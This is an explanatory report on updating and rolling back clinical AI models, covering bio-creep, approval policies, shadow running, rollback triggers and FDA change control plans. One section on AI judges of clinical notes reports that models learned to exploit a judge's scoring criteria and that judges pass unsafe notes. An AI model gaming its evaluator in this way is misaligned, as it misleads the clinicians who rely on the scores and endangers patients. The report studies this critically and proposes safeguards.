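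- With a faster shift through three populations, learning and potential rose sharply whenever a new population appeared. The highest AUROC came at the second update, when potential was lowest, which suggests that an easier test set explained much of the high score.

These were simulated shifts in one imaging task, with equal numbers of patients with and without disease. The measures help explain a change in score but don't include a standard for deciding whether to release a version. They also rely on recorded outcomes. In the earlier example of an alert that switched itself off, the retrained version was better calibrated than the original on the latest records. A score based on calibration would therefore have shown positive learning, even though releasing the new version led to 200 more deteriorations a year.

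### Bio-creep

A hospital may accept a small loss in one measure if a new version is better in another or easier to run. The largest loss it will accept is called the non-inferiority margin. Suppose the hospital can measure sensitivity exactly, the margin is two percentage points of sensitivity, and each of ten updates loses one point.

| Update | Sensitivity | Loss from previous version | Loss from original version |
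|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 78% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3 | 77% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 10 | 70% | 1 point | 10 points |

If the hospital compares each update with the previous version, all ten pass, and the alert ends up missing 50 more patients a year than the original did. If it compares each update with the original instead, the third one fails. This gradual decline through passing updates is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials. The danger is greater for software because developers can propose new versions much more often than drug companies can propose new drugs.

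Developers may propose a worse version because they wanted a simpler model with fewer inputs, overfit the training data, or trained on records that no longer represent current patients.

Comparing a new version only with the original has a different weakness. If earlier updates raised sensitivity from 80% to 88%, a new version at 79% would still pass, and the hospital would lose the entire improvement plus one percentage point. The FDA therefore recommends comparing a new version with both the original and the most recent one.

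### Approval policies and their costs

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several automatic policies for approving updates. Except for those that approved everything or nothing, the policies required a new version to improve either sensitivity or specificity without lowering the other by more than five points.

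The table shows average results from 50 runs of three scenarios. In the first, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, switching which one it lowered each time, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. In the second, the proposed updates improved for a while, then repeatedly got worse and better. In the third, the developer kept retraining the same kind of model on a growing set of records.

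| Policy | New version compared with | Worsening proposals: final sensitivity | Fluctuating proposals: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing; approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | Last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | All approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
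| BABR | All approved versions | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Fixed | Nothing; never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

Reset allowed bio-creep in the first scenario, and Baseline lost earlier gains in the second. BAC and BABR avoided both problems and are the only policies that permit updates while guaranteeing a limit on errors.

BAC stands for "bad approval count". A bad approval is one that would fail a comparison with any previously approved version. The policy guarantees that the expected number of bad approvals in a window of W rounds is no more than α. In the simulations, W was 15 and α was 0.2. For a hospital that considered an update every quarter, this would allow an average of about one bad approval every 19 years. Each test uses part of the error allowance, and that part becomes available again once the test falls outside the window. With an infinite window, it would never become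 available again, and eventually almost no update could pass.

BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", rewards real progress. It designates a version as a benchmark when that version proves better than the previous benchmark, and it guarantees that

E[bad approvals] / E[1 + new benchmarks] ≤ α

Each new benchmark therefore adds to the error allowance for later tests. The policy counts benchmarks instead of approvals because a company could inflate its approval count by switching back and forth between two similar versions.

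These guarantees delay good updates. In the third scenario, every policy that allowed updates eventually reached a sensitivity of about 95%, but BAC and BABR took longer, so their average sensitivity was 1.5 points below Reset's. At the invented hospital, that would mean seven or eight more missed patients a year. By comparison, bio-creep under Reset in the first scenario lowered sensitivity by 7.3 points, or about 36 more missed patients a year. In a fourth scenario, where each proposal was four points better in both measures than the last approved version, average sensitivity was 75.3% with BAC, 77.1% with Reset and 79.0% with Blind. A strict policy is therefore most valuable when a hospital has reason to doubt the proposals.

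The guarantees assume that patients and data sources do not change, which is a serious limitation because change in patients or care is a main reason to update a clinical model. Feng and colleagues found that BAC still controlled errors under some changes over time, as long as the same versions remained better than the others. When the ranking of versions kept changing, average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% without any updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) identifies the same limitation in the earlier guarantees and studies policies for changing populations. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle updates in between.

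### Failing to find harm is not proof of safety

Even when nothing is changing, the invented hospital would struggle to prove that an update is within a narrow margin. A test in which an equally good version has an 80% chance of passing, and a version exactly at the margin has a 5% chance, requires roughly

n = 6.2 × d / m²

deteriorations. Here m is the margin, and d is the share of deteriorating patients on whom the old and new versions disagree. If they disagree on 10%, a two-point margin requires about 1,550 deteriorations, or three years of data. A five-point margin requires about 250, or six months. The hospital could collect these cases by shadow running, in which it runs the new version on live patients without showing clinicians the outputs.

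A team that doesn't want to wait may release any version for which it finds no statistically significant harm. Zhang and colleagues point out that this reverses the burden of proof, because poor data then make approval easier. Suppose a new version lowers the alert's sensitivity from 80% to 75%, and the hospital's margin is two points. If the versions disagree on 10% of deteriorating patients, the chances of release are approximately:

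| Deteriorations in the test | Release unless the test shows harm | Release only if the test shows the loss is within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (one month) | 85% | 1.2% |
| 125 (three months) | 72% | 0.3% |
| 500 (one year) | 31% | Less than 0.1% |

The problem is worse in subgroups, where losses can also disappear into an average. Suppose 50 of the 500 deteriorating patients speak little English, and an update changes the results like this:

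| Patients who deteriorate | Total | Caught by old version | Caught by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak little English | 50 | 40 (80%) | 32 (64%) |
| All others | 450 | 360 (80%) | 378 (84%) |
| All | 500 | 400 (80%) | 410 (82%) |

The update looks like an improvement overall, but it misses eight more patients in the smaller group than the old version does. Three months of data would include about 12 deteriorations in that group, and the update would miss about two more of them. A statistical test could not distinguish that difference from chance.

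Checking more groups for harm can make a harmful update more likely to be released. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave an update a score loss of 0.022 in one group, just above their tolerance of 0.020. With 512 examples, a rule that released any update without detected harm released this one in 92.7% of trials. When they added 31 groups that the update did not harm, the figure rose to 99.7%, because correcting for 32 tests made harm harder to detect in each group. Larger losses would be easier to detect.

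Requiring proof of an acceptable loss in every group lowered the figure to 2.6%. This rule needs no correction for the number of groups, because a harmful version can pass only if it passes by mistake in the group it harms. But good updates also have to pass in every group. In experiments with a public dataset of digits, the rule rejected every update, even when the update improved average accuracy.

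A rule this strict could stop the invented hospital from updating its alert at all. Even with a five-point margin, the hospital would need about 250 deteriorations in each group, which would take five years to collect for patients who speak little English. It could combine data with other hospitals, accept a wider margin for small groups, or ask clinicians to review the cases that the old version caught and the new one misses. The clinicians' review might reveal a pattern that the numbers are too small to show, though it would not prove that the update is safe.

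### Language models as judges

The methods above compare predictions with recorded outcomes. A clinical note written by a language model has no such outcome, so someone has to read and judge it. Software can write notes faster than clinicians can review them, and developers now also use other language models, called AI judges, to grade the notes against written criteria.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, argue that a judge becomes part of the intervention when its scores determine which version a hospital uses. In their example, an AI scribe, which drafts notes from a patient's visit, leaves out the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't cover follow-up instructions, the note may still get a good score. A team that keeps choosing the highest-scoring version could make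 such omissions more common while the scores improve.

This resembles selection bias, but a larger set of test cases will not fix it, because a judge that overlooks a certain kind of error will keep overlooking it, while luck tends to average out. In one cited study, eight judge designs were good at detecting added or altered facts but little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In another, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

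A high rate of agreement with clinicians can hide these failures. Suppose clinicians consider five of 100 notes unsafe, and the judge passes all five but wrongly flags five safe ones. The judge agrees with the clinicians on 90% of the notes but catches none of the unsafe ones. In a study of a pediatric system, judges that gave pass or fail verdicts passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians rated unsafe.

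A second judge may not be enough, because different language models can share the same weaknesses. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the new and old versions directly on sealed cases not used in development. The assessors should not know which version produced each output or what score the judge gave it, and the team should set the acceptance standard in advance. They also recommend that clinicians review a random sample of the outputs the judge passed, since a judge can't refer errors it doesn't detect.

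This would bring back some of the clinical review that judges are meant to replace, but only for release decisions and samples of notes. The case for it is strong in principle, but the evidence is thin. Many of the cited studies are preprints, and the two clinical studies in which models learned to exploit a judge's criteria did not measure harm to patients. The proposed safeguards have also not been tested together. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the FDA asks in its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices how to evaluate an AI supervisor, but doesn't specify what evidence should support an update selected by a judge.

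## Releasing an update and rolling it back

Testing a new version of the deterioration alert on stored records can't show whether the hospital's live data feeds will supply the same inputs, or how nurses will respond to the new alerts. The hospital can find out more safely by releasing the version in stages and keeping the old one ready to restore.

| Stage | What staff can learn within weeks | What they still won't know |
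|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Whether inputs arrive, how many alerts to expect, where the versions disagree | How nurses respond, and whether patients benefit |
| Release to a few wards | Nurses' workload, response times and complaints | Whether accuracy has changed |
| Comparison over several months | Whether sensitivity has changed a lot | Whether it has changed a little, or only in a small group |
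| Wider release | Problems specific to other wards | How patients would have fared with the old version |

### Shadow running

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a shadow run, with the model's outputs hidden from clinicians, exposed a serious failure in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from training. In the shadow run, from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, and it flagged every kidney.

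The new patients were younger, and more of them had a blocked right kidney, so the team tried adding age and kidney side to the model. The AUROC rose only to 0.51. The main cause of the poor performance was the file format. The training images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the original model's AUROC rose to 0.84. After retraining, it was 0.92 in a second shadow run.

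Shadow running can reveal missing inputs, slow scoring and too many alerts before they affect care, but not how the software affects staff. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) notes, for example, that a silent test can't directly show whether software reduces pathologists' workload.

Late outcomes also limit shadow running. Two weeks of it at the invented hospital would cover about 385 patients and 50 alerts, but only about 19 patients who would deteriorate. If the model predicted readmission within 30 days, no patient would have completed the follow-up period by then. *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests measuring an earlier event that correlates with the outcome. This is quicker, but a version of the model might predict the earlier event well and the final outcome badly.

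A comparison made during shadow running can also unfairly favor the new version, because nurses are still acting on the old version's alerts. Suppose each version catches 400 of the 500 patients heading for deterioration, though not exactly the same 400, and treatment averts half of the deteriorations flagged by the old version. Only 300 patients then deteriorate, and the old version flagged 200 of them, so its measured detection rate is 67% rather than 80%.

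| Who would catch the patient | Patients | Recorded deteriorations with old version in use | Recorded deteriorations with new version in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 370 | 185 | 185 |
| Only the old version | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Only the new version | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Neither | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 500 | 300 | 300 |

During shadow running, the new version appears to catch 215 of 300 deteriorations (71.7%) and the old one 200 (66.7%). After the release, the new version appears to catch 200 and the old one 215. The two are equally sensitive, but a committee might approve the new version for its apparent lead and then withdraw it for its apparent decline. If the hospital randomly assigned half its patients to each version and pooled the results, the two biases would cancel in this example.

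A review led by Adelaide University researchers found that such tests vary widely in their methods and measures and have no clear guidelines, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

### A few wards first

Software companies often use a canary release, in which a small share of users gets the new version first. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for models shared between hospitals: local validation, a limited pilot group, then broad deployment. The invented hospital could assign patients to versions at random, but a nurse might then get alerts from two versions on the same shift. Releasing by ward avoids this, but patients on different wards may not be comparable.

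If the hospital started with wards that admit a fifth of its patients, staff there would see about five alerts and just over one recorded deterioration a week. Within a month, the hospital could learn whether nurses understand the new alerts and have time to answer them, but it would learn almost nothing about accuracy.

Even a full release might not show that a better version helps. If the new version's true sensitivity is 84% instead of 80%, and treatment still averts half of the flagged deteriorations, recorded deteriorations across the hospital would fall from 300 a year to 290. Chance typically moves that total by about 17. Staged release can therefore catch bad failures early, but evidence that a version is slightly better has to come from the larger tests before release.

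The old version should keep scoring patients in the background after the wider release. Its scores show where the versions disagree and confirm that the old version still runs.

### What a rollback requires

Detailed accounts of clinical rollbacks are scarce. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development and found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. One study described replacing a model, and another compared software versions. Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in 2020 without restoring an earlier version. Much of the practical advice therefore comes from software engineering.

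*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends treating the whole configuration, not the model alone, as the unit of rollback. For the deterioration alert, that means storing at least the following:

| What to store | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The team can't reproduce the old scores |
| Alert threshold | The old model runs with the new version's threshold and fires too often or too rarely |
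| Preprocessing code | The old model gets inputs in the wrong form, like the Toronto PNG files |
| Data mappings | The old model fails to recognize a new laboratory code |
| A log of each patient's inputs, score, time and model version | The team can't find the patients affected by a fault |

The alert threshold is easy to overlook in a rollback. If the team restored the old weights but left in place a threshold low enough to catch 90% of deteriorating patients, nurses would get about 45 alerts a week instead of 26.

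The log has to be reliable enough for an investigation. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log for AI systems that coordinate care, such as transfers to nursing facilities. Each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who recomputes the chain can detect a later edit. The fingerprints alone can't stop someone with high-level access from deleting the end of the log or replacing it. The team has demonstrated the system on stored records but not in live care.

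A hospital should also decide before the release what would trigger a rollback, because staff who have spent months on a new version may find reasons to wait. The invented hospital might set these triggers:

- If an important input is missing for an hour, the person on duty switches to a fallback immediately.
- If the pilot wards get more than ten alerts in a week, twice the usual number, the team investigates within a day. This would happen by chance about once a year.
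- If a patient deteriorates whom the old version flagged and the new one missed, a clinician reviews the case that day.
- If a control chart for missed patients signals, the committee meets that week.

A single missed patient shouldn't automatically cause a rollback, since even a better version will miss some patients that the old one would have caught. The reviewer should look for a pattern, such as several missed patients who all lacked the same measurement.

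A trigger also needs a suitable baseline. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a study of robot software, tested a rule that restored the previous version when performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. The researchers introduced three bad updates in each of four runs. The rule caught all three in three runs but none in the fourth, where no drop exceeded 15%. A test before release rejected all 12 bad updates. A moving baseline can also hide a slow decline, as in bio-creep, so a hospital should compare performance with a fixed reference too.

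Finally, a named person must have the authority to act, with a deputy for nights and weekends. A committee that meets monthly can decide whether to retire a model, but it can't respond when a data feed breaks overnight. The named person also needs a quick way to tell the wards which version is running and whether to trust its alerts.

### Why the old version may no longer work

Rolling back an update restores a version that may be out of date. If deteriorations have become rarer since that version was last updated, for reasons unrelated to the model, its predicted risks will be too high. The hospital may have replaced it for this reason. Rolling back then brings back a known problem in place of the new one, which may be sensible for a week but not for a year.

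The old model's data feed may also have changed. Suppose the new version came with a new mapping for the renamed oxygen field. If the team restores the old mapping along with the old model, the model will again mistake patients on high-flow oxygen for patients breathing room air. The team needs to restore the old model's input format but keep the connection to the renamed field. If a faulty feed caused the new version's problem, the old version may fail in the same way.

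Clinicians may have adapted to the new version, too. Nurses learn which patients an alert tends to catch and which ones they have to watch themselves. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, discuss ways to measure how far an update might upset such expectations. An existing measure, backwards trust compatibility, is

Patients both versions classify correctly / patients the old version classifies correctly

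In an example with 11 patients, an update raises the number of correct classifications from nine to ten. But it misclassifies one of the nine patients the old version classified correctly, so its compatibility with the old version is 8/9.

A rollback is also an update, and its compatibility can differ from that of the original release. Suppose the old version catches 400 deteriorating patients and the new version catches 420, with 380 caught by both. Among deteriorating patients, the release has a compatibility of 380/400, or 95%. The rollback has a compatibility of 380/420, or about 90%, because nurses who have come to rely on the new version lose 40 of its correct alerts.

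Compatibility by this measure changes with the alert threshold. Ötles and colleagues propose a rank-based version for staff who use scores to compare patients. It considers pairs in which one patient has the outcome and the other doesn't. Of the pairs that the old version ranks correctly, it gives the share that the new version also ranks correctly. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee high compatibility. If two versions have AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.87, compatibility could be as low as

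(0.85 + 0.87 − 1) / 0.85 = 85%

The researchers also used records from 8,577 intensive care patients to train models with a penalty for reversing pairs that the old version had ranked correctly. With one setting, average compatibility was 0.966, compared with 0.947 for ordinary updates. The AUROC was 0.009 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team didn't study clinicians, so nobody knows whether a gain of this size would affect their decisions. Ötles and colleagues think the older measure better matches what users expect from an alert that fires at a fixed threshold.

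Making fewer changes also helps keep a model familiar to clinicians. *Lessons learned from the hospital to home community care program in Singapore* reports that officials kept a readmission model essentially unchanged from 2018 to 2022, apart from adjustments for drift, to give ward clinicians a stable tool. This makes sense if the adjustments keep the model accurate enough, but it means forgoing improvements.

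### Choosing a fallback

A hospital that withdraws an update could restore the previous version as it was, recalibrate that version, use a simple bedside score that adds points for abnormal vital signs, or run no alert at all.

| Fallback | When it is a good choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | It worked until recently and its inputs are intact | It may be stale |
| Previous version, recalibrated | Its ranking is good but its risks are too high or too low | It needs recent scores and outcomes |
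| Bedside score | The model's data feeds have failed | It may be less accurate and take nurses' time |
| No alert | False alerts are causing harm, or nothing else is safe | Nobody gets a warning |

Recalibration is quick only if the hospital has prepared for it. If the old version has kept running in the background, the team already has its scores for recent patients. Otherwise, the team could use the old version to rescore those patients from stored inputs, or spend about six weeks collecting data until 60 more patients deteriorate. Either way, the team has to allow for the effect of alerts on the recorded outcomes.

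The hospital should compare a faulty alert with the available alternatives. With the oxygen fault, the deterioration alert catches 68% of deteriorating patients instead of 80%, and prevents 170 deteriorations a year instead of 200. Turning it off would therefore lead to more than three additional deteriorations a week until the hospital had a replacement. If a bedside score caught 60% and staff responded equally well, it would prevent 150 a year, so the faulty alert would still be the better choice for the few days needed to fix the field.

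The answer changes if the fault sends the wards many false alerts, because nurses may stop responding to the true ones. It also changes if nobody knows how bad the fault is, since a bedside score that nurses can check by hand is probably safer than a model whose errors are unknown. If the hospital turns the alert off completely, it has to tell the wards at once, or nurses may assume that a patient without an alert is safe.

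### The "Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?" framework

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) turns many of these choices into automatic rules and tests them in simulations. When monitoring detects a change, the software retrains the model only if enough recent outcomes are known and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise, it alerts a person and keeps the current version running.

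A retrained version goes through a two-stage release:

1. It handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have known outcomes.
2. It handles all cases until 600 have known outcomes, while the old version scores them in the background.

The software restores the old version if any of these things happens during the release:

- The new version's accuracy falls below the old version's by more than a set margin.
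- The input data look corrupt for a sustained period, for instance because a measurement is stuck at one value.
- The new version is less accurate than always predicting the most common outcome.
- Outcomes stop arriving for too long.

A new version that passes both stages replaces the old one only if it did better by a clear enough margin on the cases where the two disagreed.

When outcomes are late, the software rolls back a new version if it disagrees with the old one because it makes the same prediction every time, while the old version's predictions still vary. Disagreement alone does not trigger a rollback, because if the relationship between inputs and outcomes has reversed, a correct new version will disagree with a stale one about nearly every case.

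After a rollback, the software pauses retraining for a time that depends on the cause. If the cause was corrupt data, the pause lasts until the data have been clean for 200 cases in a row or a time limit passes. If the cause was poor accuracy, the pause is shorter, and the software can end it early if performance drops severely.

Sadeghian and colleagues tested the rules on 13 streams of data about subjects such as electricity, weather, flights and insects. Eight were real, and the other five were real data with changes or faults added. The team scored each policy by its correct predictions minus penalties for its actions. When the penalty for retraining was only as large as that for one wrong prediction, simpler policies with frequent retraining had the highest or joint-highest average score on every stream. The release rules rejected many updates that would have helped, and removing the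 staged release, along with rollback, improved the framework's score on 11 of the 13 streams.

Rollback didn't solve the problem of corrupt data. In 22 of 30 runs of a test with subtle corruption, the software rolled back a version after the corruption began. It still scored worse in all 30 runs than two policies that simply kept retraining.

The framework did better when one retraining was counted as equal to many wrong predictions. On four streams, it beat retraining on a schedule, retraining after every detected change and never retraining, but only within certain ranges of that weighting. On one stream, the range was about 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions per retraining. The separate pauses showed no benefit in their planned test. In all 30 runs of a later test, which the team designed to make the pauses matter, they let the software resume retraining before a real change arrived, while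 a single fixed pause blocked retraining every time.

None of the streams came from a hospital, and some of the rules would need changes to work in one. Only 5% of the invented hospital's patients would deteriorate without an alert, so a model that never fired would be correct for 95% of them. The actual alert is correct for about 89.5%, because catching 400 patients also produces many false alarms. The framework would therefore roll back any version that performed like the current alert. A hospital would need a measure that counts a missed deterioration as worse than a false alarm. Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings could change if some errors matter more than others.

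In hospitals, the rule that compares the new version with the old one would also tend to reject good updates, because treatment removes some of the new version's successes from the records, as in the earlier example. The simulations did not have this problem because acting on a prediction never changed the outcome.

Late outcomes also make the process slow. If the monitor detects the change before enough outcomes for retraining have arrived, the whole cycle takes about

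(τ + 0.7W) + (τ + W₁/p) + (τ + W₂)

cases. Here τ is the delay before an outcome is known, W is the training window, W₁ and W₂ are the numbers of outcomes needed in the two stages, and p is the share of cases sent to the new version in the first stage. With the default settings, this is

(800 + 1,890) + (800 + 1,500) + (800 + 600) = 6,390

With one prediction per admission, the invented hospital would need nearly eight months to complete a cycle. Each extra month of delay in outcomes would add three months, because the software waits for outcomes once before retraining and once in each of the two stages. The second stage's 600 patients would still include only about 30 who went on to deteriorate.

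The simulations therefore don't show which policy a hospital should choose. The framework is more useful as a list of decisions to make in advance, such as what to do when outcome data stop arriving. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that automatic rollback in healthcare could silently restore a model whose known faults had prompted the retraining, and they advise keeping a person involved.

### Patients and records after a rollback

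Restoring the old version changes only future scores. Suppose the oxygen fault appeared with a new version and lasted two weeks. The alert would have scored about 385 new patients in that time. Of the 19 who were heading for deterioration, it would have missed about six instead of four. Some patients might still be on the wards with falsely low scores. The team should use the log to rescore current patients first and tell their nurses and doctors about any whose alert status changes. Clinicians can then review the patients who have gone home, including those who received unnecessary treatment after a false alert.

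The faulty version also influenced the records that the team may later use for training. Deleting only the records of patients it flagged would distort the data, because flagged patients are usually sicker than the rest. Leaving out everyone from those two weeks would avoid this and remove less than 4% of a year's data. If the fault had lasted for most of a year, the team would probably have to keep the records, mark which version scored each patient, and correct for the treatment that followed.

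Some errors will remain in patients' charts after a rollback. If a doctor diagnosed sepsis because of a false alert, the rollback won't remove the diagnosis from the chart, and other doctors and models may rely on it. Someone has to find the entry and correct it.

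## The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Suppose a company sells the deterioration alert to US hospitals, and the FDA has authorized it as a medical device. The authorization covers the version that the agency reviewed. If the company retrains the model in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, it generally has to file a new application before hospitals can use the new version. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the company ask for permission in advance by describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and if it authorizes both, the company can make the listed changes without filing again. The plans don't apply to models that hospitals build and use without FDA review.

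### From discussion paper to statute

FDA reviewers traditionally judge a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In its 2019 discussion paper, the agency proposed an exception for software that learns, based on a two-part plan. One part would list the planned changes, and the other would describe how the company would make and test them. The FDA later added a third part on benefits and risks.

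Congress gave the plans a statutory basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers premarket approval, which high-risk devices need, and the 510(k) process, which most AI devices go through. In the 510(k) process, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. On either route, a company doesn't have to file again for a change that is consistent with its authorized plan. The FDA can set performance requirements for such changes and require the company to give notice if the device doesn't work as the plan intended. The agency also accepts plans through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices with no predicate.

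The FDA issued draft guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. Al-Faruque (2024) reports in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* that the final version added a section on version control. Each plan now has a title and version number, which the FDA cites in the letter authorizing the device.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. It wrote the current version to support "iterative improvement through modifications" while keeping reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the same three parts and example scenarios as in the December 2024 text, so the reissue seems to have changed little of substance. The guidance is nonbinding, and a company can propose another approach that satisfies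 the statute.

Some lawyers think the FDA allows these plans to cover less than Congress did. The agency requires planned changes to stay within a device's intended use, and generally within its indications for use, which specify the patients and conditions it is for. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change*, a commentary on a separate draft about devices of all kinds, argues that plans should be able to cover major changes, including new intended uses. It says companies can already request such changes through supplementary applications, which Congress meant the plans to replace. FDA official Jessica Paulsen has advised companies against seeking new intended uses through the plans. Some "shoot for the moon" and even try to modify the intended use, she said at a conference covered by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

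### What a plan contains

Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, a set of agency slides that cite the current guidance, summarizes the three parts:

- The description of modifications sets out what the manufacturer "intends the algorithm to become as it learns".
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and release each change while keeping the device safe and effective.
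- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends listing only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. These might include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting readings from another make of monitor, or adapting the device to a group of patients the company previously had too little data on.

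The modification protocol has four components. The right-hand column shows what the company might write for the deterioration alert.

| Component | What the FDA wants to know | Possible commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Where new data will come from, how the company will establish the true outcome, and how it will keep test data from developers | Test only on hospitals that supplied no training data |
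| Retraining | What triggers it, which parts of the model can change, and how the company will limit overfitting | Retrain each spring with the same inputs and type of model |
| Performance evaluation | Measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests | Fewer false alerts, with sensitivity at most five points below the original's |
| Update procedures | How a version reaches hospitals, how users learn about it, and how the company monitors it | Send release notes, revise the label and report accuracy every quarter |

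If a new version fails its performance test and the company can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the change out. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Retesting makes sense if a file was corrupt, for example, but a company that wants to retest has a reason to look for an unrelated cause. The FDA asks what will stop developers from learning too much about test data they reuse, but it doesn't limit how many times they can use it.

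The impact assessment compares the device after each change with the unmodified device, then considers how the changes interact. For example, the company might plan to retrain the deterioration alert and to accept readings from a new wearable sensor. Each change could be acceptable on its own, but the sensor might produce more missing values, which the retrained model might handle badly.

### The intensive care alarm

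One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the deterioration alert. The software takes signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from an intensive care monitor. It sounds an alarm when its model detects patterns that occur as a patient becomes unstable.

Under its plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The new version must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA writes the baseline sensitivity as y% and the margin as z%, without giving actual numbers.

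Suppose the baseline is 80% and the margin is five percentage points. The company tests both versions on 500 patients who became unstable and 9,500 who did not:

| | Original version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable patients detected | 400 (80%) | 395 (79%) |
| False alarms | 950 (10%) | 760 (8%) |

The drop in false alarms is far larger than chance would explain. Sensitivity is one point lower, and if the versions disagree on about 10% of the unstable patients, the true loss is unlikely to exceed 3.3 points. The retrained version therefore passes, and the company can release it without a new submission. The company updates the label, informs users and documents the change in its quality system. With a margin of two points, the same version would fail. The margin is always measured from the original device, which guards against bio-creep, the build-up of small losses over successive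 updates.

In the FDA's second scenario, retraining leaves sensitivity and the false-alarm rate unchanged, but the company notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. To add this ability to the device's indications for use, the company needs a new submission, because the plan contains no methods for testing predictions of a future state and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

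The distinction matters even though the company already has the model and it appears to do more than before, because the original tests didn't cover predicting instability. The company would have to decide how far ahead a correct warning can come, and nurses would need to know what to do for a patient who still looks well. Feedback is another problem, though the FDA doesn't mention it in this example. Treatment can prevent predicted instability from appearing in the records, whereas it can't change readings that have already set off an alarm.

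### Departing from a plan

The FDA considers it a deviation when a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its authorized plan, for example because retraining fails or a version misses its performance criteria. Deciding not to make a planned change is not a deviation.

In another of the agency's examples, a manufacturer has a plan to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. It makes the change listed in the plan, but still needs a new submission because it had to use a different reference standard (the way of establishing the right answer) from the one in its protocol. A company would also need a new submission if its plan defined sepsis by Sepsis-3 and it tested a new version against billing codes.

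A device that deviates from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that companies may not distribute. The FDA can seize such products or seek an injunction. A company usually needs a new submission to change the plan, for example to widen its sensitivity margin.

Section 515C also prevents companies from using another product's updates to lower the standard for their own. A competitor that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. The agency doesn't intend to re-examine the earlier planned changes when it reviews that submission, but it asks for a summary of them and for the device's current performance.

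### Automatic updates, local versions and rollback

The FDA's willingness to consider automatic updates depends on the device's benefits and risks, the proposed changes and the agency's experience with such plans. The agency encourages companies to discuss these plans with reviewers before applying.

No public account appears to identify a device that the FDA has authorized to update itself automatically. In December 2024, just after the final guidance appeared, Healthcare Dive described marketed AI devices as locked. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 briefing doesn't mention an automatically updating device. This is only modest evidence that none exists, because public summaries of the plans leave out many details.

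Plans can also allow different versions of the software at different hospitals. In the permitted scenario of the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains its software for patients with a particular disorder and checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events. It then releases the update only at the relevant sites, with a label explaining how the model accounts for local experience and prevalence.

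Meeting the same standard at each hospital could take a long time. About 250 deteriorations were needed in the earlier calculation for a five-point sensitivity margin. Ten hospitals with 500 a year each would together reach that number in about 18 days, while a single hospital with 200 a year would need 15 months. A company might therefore plan retraining for all its customers but allow small hospitals to change only the alert threshold or the intercept.

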